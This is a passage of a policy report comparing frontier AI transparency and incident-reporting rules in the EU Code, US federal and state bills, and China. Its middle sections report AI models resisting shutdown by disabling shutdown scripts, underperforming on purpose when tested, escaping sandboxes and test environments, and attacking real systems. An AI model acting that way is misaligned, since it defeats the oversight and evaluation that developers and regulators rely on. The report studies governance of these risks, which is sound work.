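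| Enforcement | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Enforceable NIST standards |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Cantwell opposes a broad federal override |

Anthropic published its own proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, in 2025 and offered it to legislators at the state, federal or international level. It covers only the largest developers and asks them to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared nine texts, counted the framework among the lightest, and found it surprising that Anthropic had left out measures to secure model weights. The other eight texts all include some security measures.

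### Where the FRONTIER Act would meet the Code

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would close the gap in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It covers help with a "cyber weapon" as well as with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk even if people directed the attack. The bill also defines critical safety incidents more broadly, to include any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and any loss of control. It doesn't define loss of control, which would probably cause arguments. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, said at its introduction that a model had broken out of its developer's test environment that week, and that such incidents should not be kept secret.

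A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after first having reason to believe it had occurred. The Code allows five days for a theft of weights and two for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. A company could use one report of a theft for both authorities if it sent it within the American limit of 72 hours, but if its model had disrupted a power grid, it would have to report within the European limit of two days.

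The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to send unredacted versions of what they publish to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. California lets developers redact what they publish and keep the full version themselves. The bill's approach resembles the Code's, under which the AI Office receives the full framework and model report. The bill is less clear about audit reports. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted report, while another seems to require an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

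The bill would still leave large gaps between US law and the Code. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be subject to the Code's safety duties but not the American ones. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise the American thresholds. The bill also leaves out manipulation and the wider harms to fundamental rights and society that companies are asked to look for under the Code.

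The standard for acceptable risk also differs. The Code requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk and leave a safety margin. The FRONTIER Act would have verification organisations judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A very useful model could pass that test even if its risk would exceed a fixed limit.

The bill's sections on transparency and auditing don't cite the Code, but they require frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for those frameworks. The Under Secretary could borrow heavily from the Code to align with Europe, but the bill's wording would also allow much less demanding requirements.

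### The White House's position

President Trump's administration has opposed state AI laws from the start. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

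The administration became more interested in safety in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review before such models could be released. The order that followed in June made the review voluntary, letting companies decide whether to give the government access to a model before release.

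The body that does this testing began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how CAISSI's mission has changed and whether cuts or changes in staff have affected its independence. By June the center had agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The federal government may therefore already know more about some unreleased models than California does, but only because the companies agreed to the testing, which they have no legal duty to do.

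On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit reported that month that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". The Code is also voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the AI Act. No federal frontier safety law would apply to a company that left the accord.

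### A floor or a ceiling

The main dispute over a federal law is whether states could still require more of developers than it does. The FRONTIER Act would bar them from doing so on the subjects it covers. Its sponsors say the preemption clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, though state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current minimum requirements into a maximum, and called this a "generational mistake". He worries that Congress moves more slowly than the technology. If a new danger appeared the year after a federal law passed, states would have to wait for Congress to amend the law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress not to override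 state laws, and to let state officials enforce any federal ones.

Supporters of a ceiling think that having many sets of rules is itself a burden. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the state laws. He writes that experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". After the midterms, he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) that the president would veto heavy-handed bills, so Congress should write a light-touch law that addresses the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

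The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, and a small company could struggle to follow them all. But the frontier laws cover only a handful of companies, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. A developer can meet New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere and satisfy California at little extra cost. Illinois differs by requiring outside evaluations, and more states could add differences of their own, so the argument may become stronger.

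Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, responds to fears of heavy-handed regulation by pointing to the FRONTIER Act. He considers it the most promising federal proposal so far because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Instead, licensed verification organisations would judge each very large developer's framework, and could change their methods as models and safety practices change. This flexibility gives a lot of power to organisations that mostly don't exist yet. Critics of regulation could also object to the bill's emergency orders, which would let a cabinet secretary stop a company from using its own model. The bill limits this power by putting the burden of proof on the Secretary at a hearing and letting the developer appeal to the federal courts.

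Londoño's case for uniformity is stronger for a common regime with Europe than for domestic policy alone. The European Commission could compare its rules much more easily with one American law than with three state laws that may diverge. But if Congress set a weak ceiling, no state could match the Code more closely than Congress had chosen to.

### What the midterms changed

Before the elections of November 2026, Republican leaders disagreed over whether Congress should act on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could slow down if they wanted to and didn't need the government to tell them (NEPM, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Senate Majority Leader John Thune saw a role for Congress, saying that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me", but Trump did not (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026).

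Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

These majorities are enough to pass a bill in the House but not to make it law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

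The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. It has 11 cosponsors from both parties, but unless it passes before the old Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting it. According to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

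Her rewrite would make the bill easier for Democrats to support and harder for Trump to sign. A federal ceiling has the opposite problem. He wants one, but WilmerHale thinks Congress is unlikely to pass a broad override of state law, and Cantwell, who opposes one, would control the Senate committee most involved. Democrats also disagree about what they want instead. Some favour NIST standards, others favour a federal charter for AI companies like those for banks, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place.

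A compromise is still possible. Congress could attach a narrow incident-reporting rule to the annual defence bill, which the president would find harder to veto, or trade a limited override of state laws for stronger audits. Public opinion might push Republicans towards a deal. The National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but says comprehensive legislation may remain out of reach before the 2028 election unless a major incident changes the politics.

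Congress can get some information without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour by their models, within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than New York's and, for most kinds of incident, the Code's. From January, the same Democrats will be able to subpoena companies that ignore the request.

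## What must Chinese developers disclose, and to whom?

Like the United States, China has no national law dedicated to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Developers' duties come from narrower regulations, most of them written by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Developers must disclose a lot of information before launching a chatbot. Nearly all of it goes to officials, and most of it concerns content the model might generate. The authorities have also written more each year about the dangers the Code covers, such as loss of control, but so far mainly in non-binding documents.

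### Which models the rules cover

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and wants to offer it as a chatbot. The company doesn't have to file anything when it finishes training, because the Chinese filing rules have no compute threshold. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

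The duties to file and to carry out a security assessment are narrower still, applying only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase the government used in 2018 rules for forums, microblogs, group chats and live streaming. A chatbot open to everyone will normally count, but a model that schedules repairs inside a factory won't.

A developer could therefore train a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous and use it privately for a year without having to file anything. It is less clear whether a developer has to file if it publishes a model's weights without running a service, because the Interim Measures don't mention weights. This gap matters more in China than elsewhere because many of its leading developers release open-weight models, though most of these developers also run a chatbot and have to file for that.

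### Two filings

The Hangzhou company has to make two separate filings, which English-language accounts often confuse.

The first filing is for the algorithm, under regulations on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022) and on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media (since January 2023). Within ten working days of starting the service, the company fills in a form on the CAC's website with its name, the type of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm. It attaches a self-assessment report and a description it is willing to publish. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to register the algorithm and issue a number, which the company must display. Anyone can look up the description, but the self-assessment stays with the authorities.

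The second filing is for the generative AI service, and it demands much more. The Interim Measures mention only a security assessment and the algorithm filing, but the CAC has built a further procedure on top of them. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews the documents and tests the model before passing the case to the national CAC. The application normally includes:

- the security assessment report;
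- the service agreement that users accept;
- the rules given to the people who label training data;
- the list of keywords the service blocks;
- the set of questions the company used to test the model.

The company waits for approval before it launches, so this filing works more like a licence. A business that only connects its app to someone else's filed model can use a simpler registration procedure.

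The public sees very little of what developers file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC publishes lists of filed services with the model's name, the company, its province and the date. It had counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. The lists contain no test results and don't show which models struggled to pass. Officials can also ask a provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithm works, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

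Formal penalties under the Interim Measures are mild, at least where no other law applies. The authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The greater threat is that a company can't launch without a filing. Companies sometimes do more than a rule demands. Samm Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, recalls that during her visit in summer 2026 many Chinese technology firms told her they were worried about new rules on companion chatbots. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores.

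### What the security assessment tests

The company can assess its own service or hire an outside firm to do it. Either way, the assessment follows a technical standard from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 published the first version, Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, in February 2024, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as formally only recommended, but a company that ignored it would struggle to complete the filing.

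The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are about accuracy and reliability in sensitive fields like medicine.

The 2024 version sets numerical pass marks. Human reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check, using keywords and classifiers, covers at least 10% of the data and has a pass mark of 98%. The company then asks the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions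 it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics entirely.

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass that part of the test. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too lax for weapons, because one complete set of instructions for a nerve agent could be enough to cause a disaster. The 31 risks do not include a model helping someone build such a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The 2024 version did tell developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of this.

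### Labels and incident reports

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. They must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of content, such as realistic images of people and cloned voices, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms must check uploaded files for these labels. Providers must also submit information about their labelling when they file. The labels are the most public part of the Chinese system, but they don't describe the model's risks.

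The duty to report incidents comes from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025. Ordinary network operators must report any incident rated "relatively major" or worse to the CAC's provincial office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must report to their sector's regulator and the police within one hour. An incident counts as relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The first report covers the time of the incident, the systems affected, the damage and the response so far. The operator must submit a full account within 30 days after it has dealt with the incident.

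These deadlines are much shorter than the Code's 2 to 15 days, but the rules cover damage to networks and data. They don't cover a model that deceives its developer or helps someone make a weapon. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If no Chinese network was damaged, Moonshot probably didn't have to report this to the CAC.

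| Duty | What the company hands over | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Basic details, self-assessment report | CAC, national or provincial | Filing number, short description |
| Generative AI service filing | Security assessment, blocked keywords, test questions, labelling rules for training data | Provincial CAC, then national CAC | Model name, company, province, date |
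| Content labelling | Labels on outputs, plus an explanation when filing | Users and platforms; CAC | The labels |
| Cybersecurity incident reports | First report within hours, full account later | Provincial CAC, or sector regulator and police | Nothing compulsory under these rules |

### Rules written for speech

Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, thinks the government reviews models mainly to check that they follow Chinese censorship requirements. The Interim Measures require public-facing services to uphold core socialist values and forbid them to incite people to undermine state sovereignty. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to invent political rumours, and Sacks quotes him describing the result as "cognitive warfare".

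Broader social stability matters too. Sacks argues that Chinese rules often follow incidents at home, because the Communist Party needs to appear responsive to keep its authority. She mentions taxi drivers in Wuhan who protested against Baidu's driverless cars. A government with these worries would have more reason to ask about services that millions of people use than about unreleased models.

The content rules are an obstacle to a common regime, because American and European governments will not adopt a test of socialist values. But the system for enforcing them could help. The CAC already receives documents on every major public chatbot in China, has provincial staff who test models, and can stop a launch. If Beijing decided to ask about biological weapons, it could add the questions to the existing procedure without creating a new regulator.

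### Severe risks in the Governance Frameworks

Chinese thinking on severe risks has developed mostly in a series of documents called the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version was released on 9 September 2024, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), which reproduces TC260's English text and was published by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described it as the first Chinese framework to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The framework said that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. It also warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

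Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, described it as a significant upgrade, drafted with research organisations and leading companies. The new version added the idea of a sudden leap in a model's intelligence, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". China Daily (2025) reported that it also listed "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons" as a risk, because training data may include the basic science behind them.

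TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, about ten days before the summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Its preface says that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and questions whether people will be able to predict or control the speed and direction of its development. The framework also calls for work on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

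Version 3.0 warns that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and may "actively deceive evaluators, conceal their true capabilities and refuse user instructions". The most striking change is a box of cases from industry reports in which several of these dangers have already occurred. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of their test environments to improve their scores and attacked real systems outside. TC260 doesn't name the companies, but the last description fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

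Public discussion of Version 3.0 is vaguer about weapons than about loss of control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, concludes that Version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans and adds many that don't appear in American documents, including cognitive warfare, loss of cultural diversity and threats to ideological security. TC260 also classes other countries' export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. Washington could accept the passages on loss of control fairly easily, but not the one on export controls.

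The framework grades risks by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. It has five grades, according to OhmyNews. Unlike the American and European thresholds, it might rank a modest model used in hospitals across the country above a more capable one in a laboratory.

TC260 also treats commercial developers' secrecy as a weakness. It complains that companies with closed models design their safety mechanisms alone, by rules that outsiders can't easily inspect. It notes problems with open models too, since users can remove their safeguards and nobody can update every copy once a flaw appears.

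### What force the frameworks have

None of the three frameworks is a law or a mandatory standard. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance. That gives the framework official weight, but the foreign ministry's spokesperson, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), presented it as a set of recommendations. A developer that ignored it would face a fine only if it also breached one of the binding rules.

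Its influence is indirect. According to OhmyNews, the frameworks shape national standards, which shape detailed rules for each industry, and companies then build those rules into their own procedures. This process has begun to work for AI agents, as described below, but it hasn't yet produced a binding test for biological weapons or deceptive models.

Officials acknowledge some of the gaps. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told state media that the assessment system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators (CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a CAC technical centre, said there was still no regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for hidden backdoors in open-source components, or of the strength of models' safeguards.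 This suggests that even the more ordinary parts of the system are unfinished.

Sacks also points to a frontier AI risk report, published in September 2026 and linked to the CAC, which she thinks could pass for an American or European safety memo. It covers attacks on power, transport and health systems as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI, and recommends evaluating models before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. Most of this is similar to the Code. But the law requires European providers to deal with such risks, while the Chinese report only recommends that developers do so.

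### What companies have promised

Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments that come closer to a Western safety framework than anything the CAC requires. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety practices, and invest in research on frontier risks. The commitments don't require a company to name a level of danger at which it would stop, and they don't give a regulator the right to see its test results.

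A longer version, the China AI Safety Commitments Framework, appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reports that the framework added promises on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry that runs the AIIA's secretariat, led the release. CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. Outsiders could compare each company's results with its promises if CAICT published them, but the announcement didn't commit CAICT to doing so.

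The framework was launched at a meeting in Shanghai hosted by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name, meaning "research network", describes it better. Founded in early 2025, it links institutions such as CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and acts as China's counterpart to the British and American government institutes that test AI models. The meeting brought together officials and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who was one of the chairs who drafted the Code. CnAISDA could help foreigners discuss test methods with China, but it has no regulatory power. A European official who wanted to know what a Chinese developer had disclosed about a model would still have to ask the CAC.

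The closest Chinese equivalent to the Code's safety chapter came from outside government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, which are close to the Code's four compulsory risks. For each, developers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" they must not cross. A model below both lines can go ahead with routine monitoring, while one between them needs stronger safeguards. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

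The laboratory tried the method on a range of recent models and published the results the same month. None crossed a red line. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks in most models. All stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research. These findings are now old, given how much models improved in the following year. They still show that a Chinese institution can produce the kind of evidence the AI Office expects in a model report and is willing to publish it, although no Chinese rule requires DeepSeek or Alibaba to do the same.

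### Agents come first

The government has moved fastest on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on them. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They focus more on what developers should be able to do than on what they should report.

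China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told the paper it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard might resemble the agent appendix to version 3.0. By OhmyNews's account, the appendix would give every agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and cancel an agent's credentials when it goes out of use. Developers could fairly easily show a regulator records of all this, but it is not yet clear whether the new standard will require them to.

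The industry ministry is meanwhile building a safety benchmark, and one of its research centres began recruiting companies and experts for it in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard behind the filings, so the centre probably started from that list. If it did, the benchmark will test more thoroughly for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and data leaks, but may add little on weapons or loss of control.

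### The law announced in November 2026

On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* reports that the plan also includes laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. If "whole life" includes development, the new rules could cover models before they are offered to the public, which the filing system doesn't do.

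Wang Ruomeng, the NDRC official who presented the plan, also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. That would be the closest China has come to a general transparency duty for AI companies. SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* and Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* both use words that mean making something public. But neither report gives a threshold, a deadline or a definition of an incident, and a later draft could easily require confidential reporting to the CAC instead. The plan also includes transition periods, regular reviews of the rules and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can experiment under looser rules.

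The law could take years. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it off the 2025 plan. Since then, models have attacked real systems, and Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese courts have meanwhile given companies a reason to keep better records of their testing. According to Sacks, the Supreme People's Court ruled in September that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage.

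Wang linked the plan to cooperation abroad, calling on governments to coordinate their regulatory frameworks, develop safety standards together, and work more closely on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents (Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026)). As an example, he said a Chinese model had recently helped with an international security incident. He was probably referring to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July attack.

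Beijing is trying to shape the international AI standards that other countries might adopt. On 24 November its market regulator said China had led work on 78 such standards, 29 on general matters such as data governance and security and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026)). China has also proposed an international guideline on the risks of generative AI, drafted with several other countries. The regulator's examples of these risks, deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data, are much closer to the concerns behind the CAC's filings than to the catastrophic risks in version 3.0.

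## How much do the three sets of rules overlap?

The Code and the American state laws require many of the same documents, but they overlap much less in the models and harms they cover. China's binding rules barely overlap with either on severe risks, although Chinese guidance now describes many of the same dangers. The table compares the Code's Safety and Security chapter, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) and China's rules for public AI services.

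| | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systemic-risk model on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Public service in mainland China that could influence opinion; no compute threshold |
| Risks covered | CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any others the developer identifies | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, loss of control; only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination, commerce and privacy |
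| Framework | Compulsory for signatories | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers | Voluntary |
| Model report | Full report by launch | Transparency report by launch | Transparency report by launch | Security assessment before launch |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 1 to 4 hours for network operators; no general deadline for model developers |
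| Recipient | AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | CAC, or sector regulator and police |
| Public share | Summaries, where necessary | Redacted framework, transparency reports | Redacted framework, transparency reports | Basic details of filed services and algorithms |
| Penalty | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Warning, correction order or suspension |

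New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline, recipient and penalty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares Chinese rules with the Code and both state laws, reports the higher fine for repeat violations. Of the three jurisdictions, only China normally requires developers to get approval before launching a chatbot, but it is also the only one with no compulsory safety framework.

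### Two hypothetical models

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains Model A, which uses 1 trillion parameters on each token and reads 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twelve times the European threshold and 1.2 times the American one. If the company has signed the Code and sells the model in Europe, it must give the AI Office a full framework and model report. California's law and, from January, New York's also require it to publish a framework and a transparency report. If it opened a public chatbot in mainland China, it would have to file there too, whatever the model's compute.

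Model A is slightly above the American threshold. If the company trained it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, training compute would fall to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. The company would then have no duties for this model under either state law, but its European duties would not change.

Model B, from a Chinese developer, is a mixture of experts with 2.5 trillion parameters, but it uses only 100 billion of them on each token. It trains on 30 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. California and New York would impose no duties on the developer, however large its revenue. The EU would presume that the model carries systemic risk, and the developer would have to meet the AI Act's duties if it put the model on the European market, even if it gave the weights away. In China, the developer would have to submit a filing, mostly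 about content, if it offered the model to the public as a chatbot.

The AI Office could therefore be the only one of these authorities entitled to a report on whether Model B could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer kept the model out of Europe, none of them, including the CAC, would be entitled to one.

China's draft export-control list contains tests of compute and model size, but it wasn't written for disclosure. The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. For example, Model A might be dense, while Model B has two and a half times as many parameters but used only 15% as much training compute. A limit on total parameters could catch Model B and miss Model A, and a limit on compute could do the reverse. Chinese regulators who wanted to reuse the list for transparency would have to decide whether they cared about size or compute.

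More models fall in Model B's range than in Model A's. Using Epoch AI's data for May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three above 10^26. Those three came from xAI and OpenAI, and CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those two companies. The law probably covers more. Anthropic has also published a framework to comply with SB 53, which suggests that outside estimates of compute miss some of the models the law covers.

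### What the studies of overlap measured

CSIS found strong agreement, partly because of the texts it chose and what it looked for in them. Its August 2026 study checks which obligations appear in each of nine texts. Only three are enacted laws, and none of the nine is a Chinese rule. The study is good evidence that American and European drafters work from the same list of measures, but it can't support a claim about all three jurisdictions.

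CSIS attributes the agreement between the American and European rules to people who worked on both sides, and doubts that Europe exported its rules to the United States. Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter. Many of the same companies and campaign groups also gave their views in both places. If this is why the texts look alike, there is less reason to expect Chinese rules to develop in the same direction, since separate institutions, the CAC and TC260, wrote them.

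Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese and American documents directly in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They read 44 government and company documents in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of the researchers then independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

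They found strong overlap in concerns that AI systems are unreliable and that users are told too little about them. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, external auditing, and licensing and registration. It was weak on risk assessments and information disclosure, the two policies that a common transparency regime would need most. So officials in both countries wanted AI to be more transparent, but they had different ideas about what developers should disclose.

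These ratings depend heavily on judgement, because the researchers did not formally measure how consistently different people labelled the passages. They are also old, since the team collected its documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, and a major source was President Biden's AI order, which has since been rescinded. The team left out state laws. Repeating the study today would probably show more agreement on dangerous capabilities, given how much TC260 has since written about loss of control. The rating for disclosure might not change much, because China's binding rules still deal mainly with content.

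The boldest claim of convergence comes from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). Drawing on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, it argues that the major powers now worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that nobody can reliably control. It proposes that they could share a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, testing before release, and a reporting window of about 72 hours.

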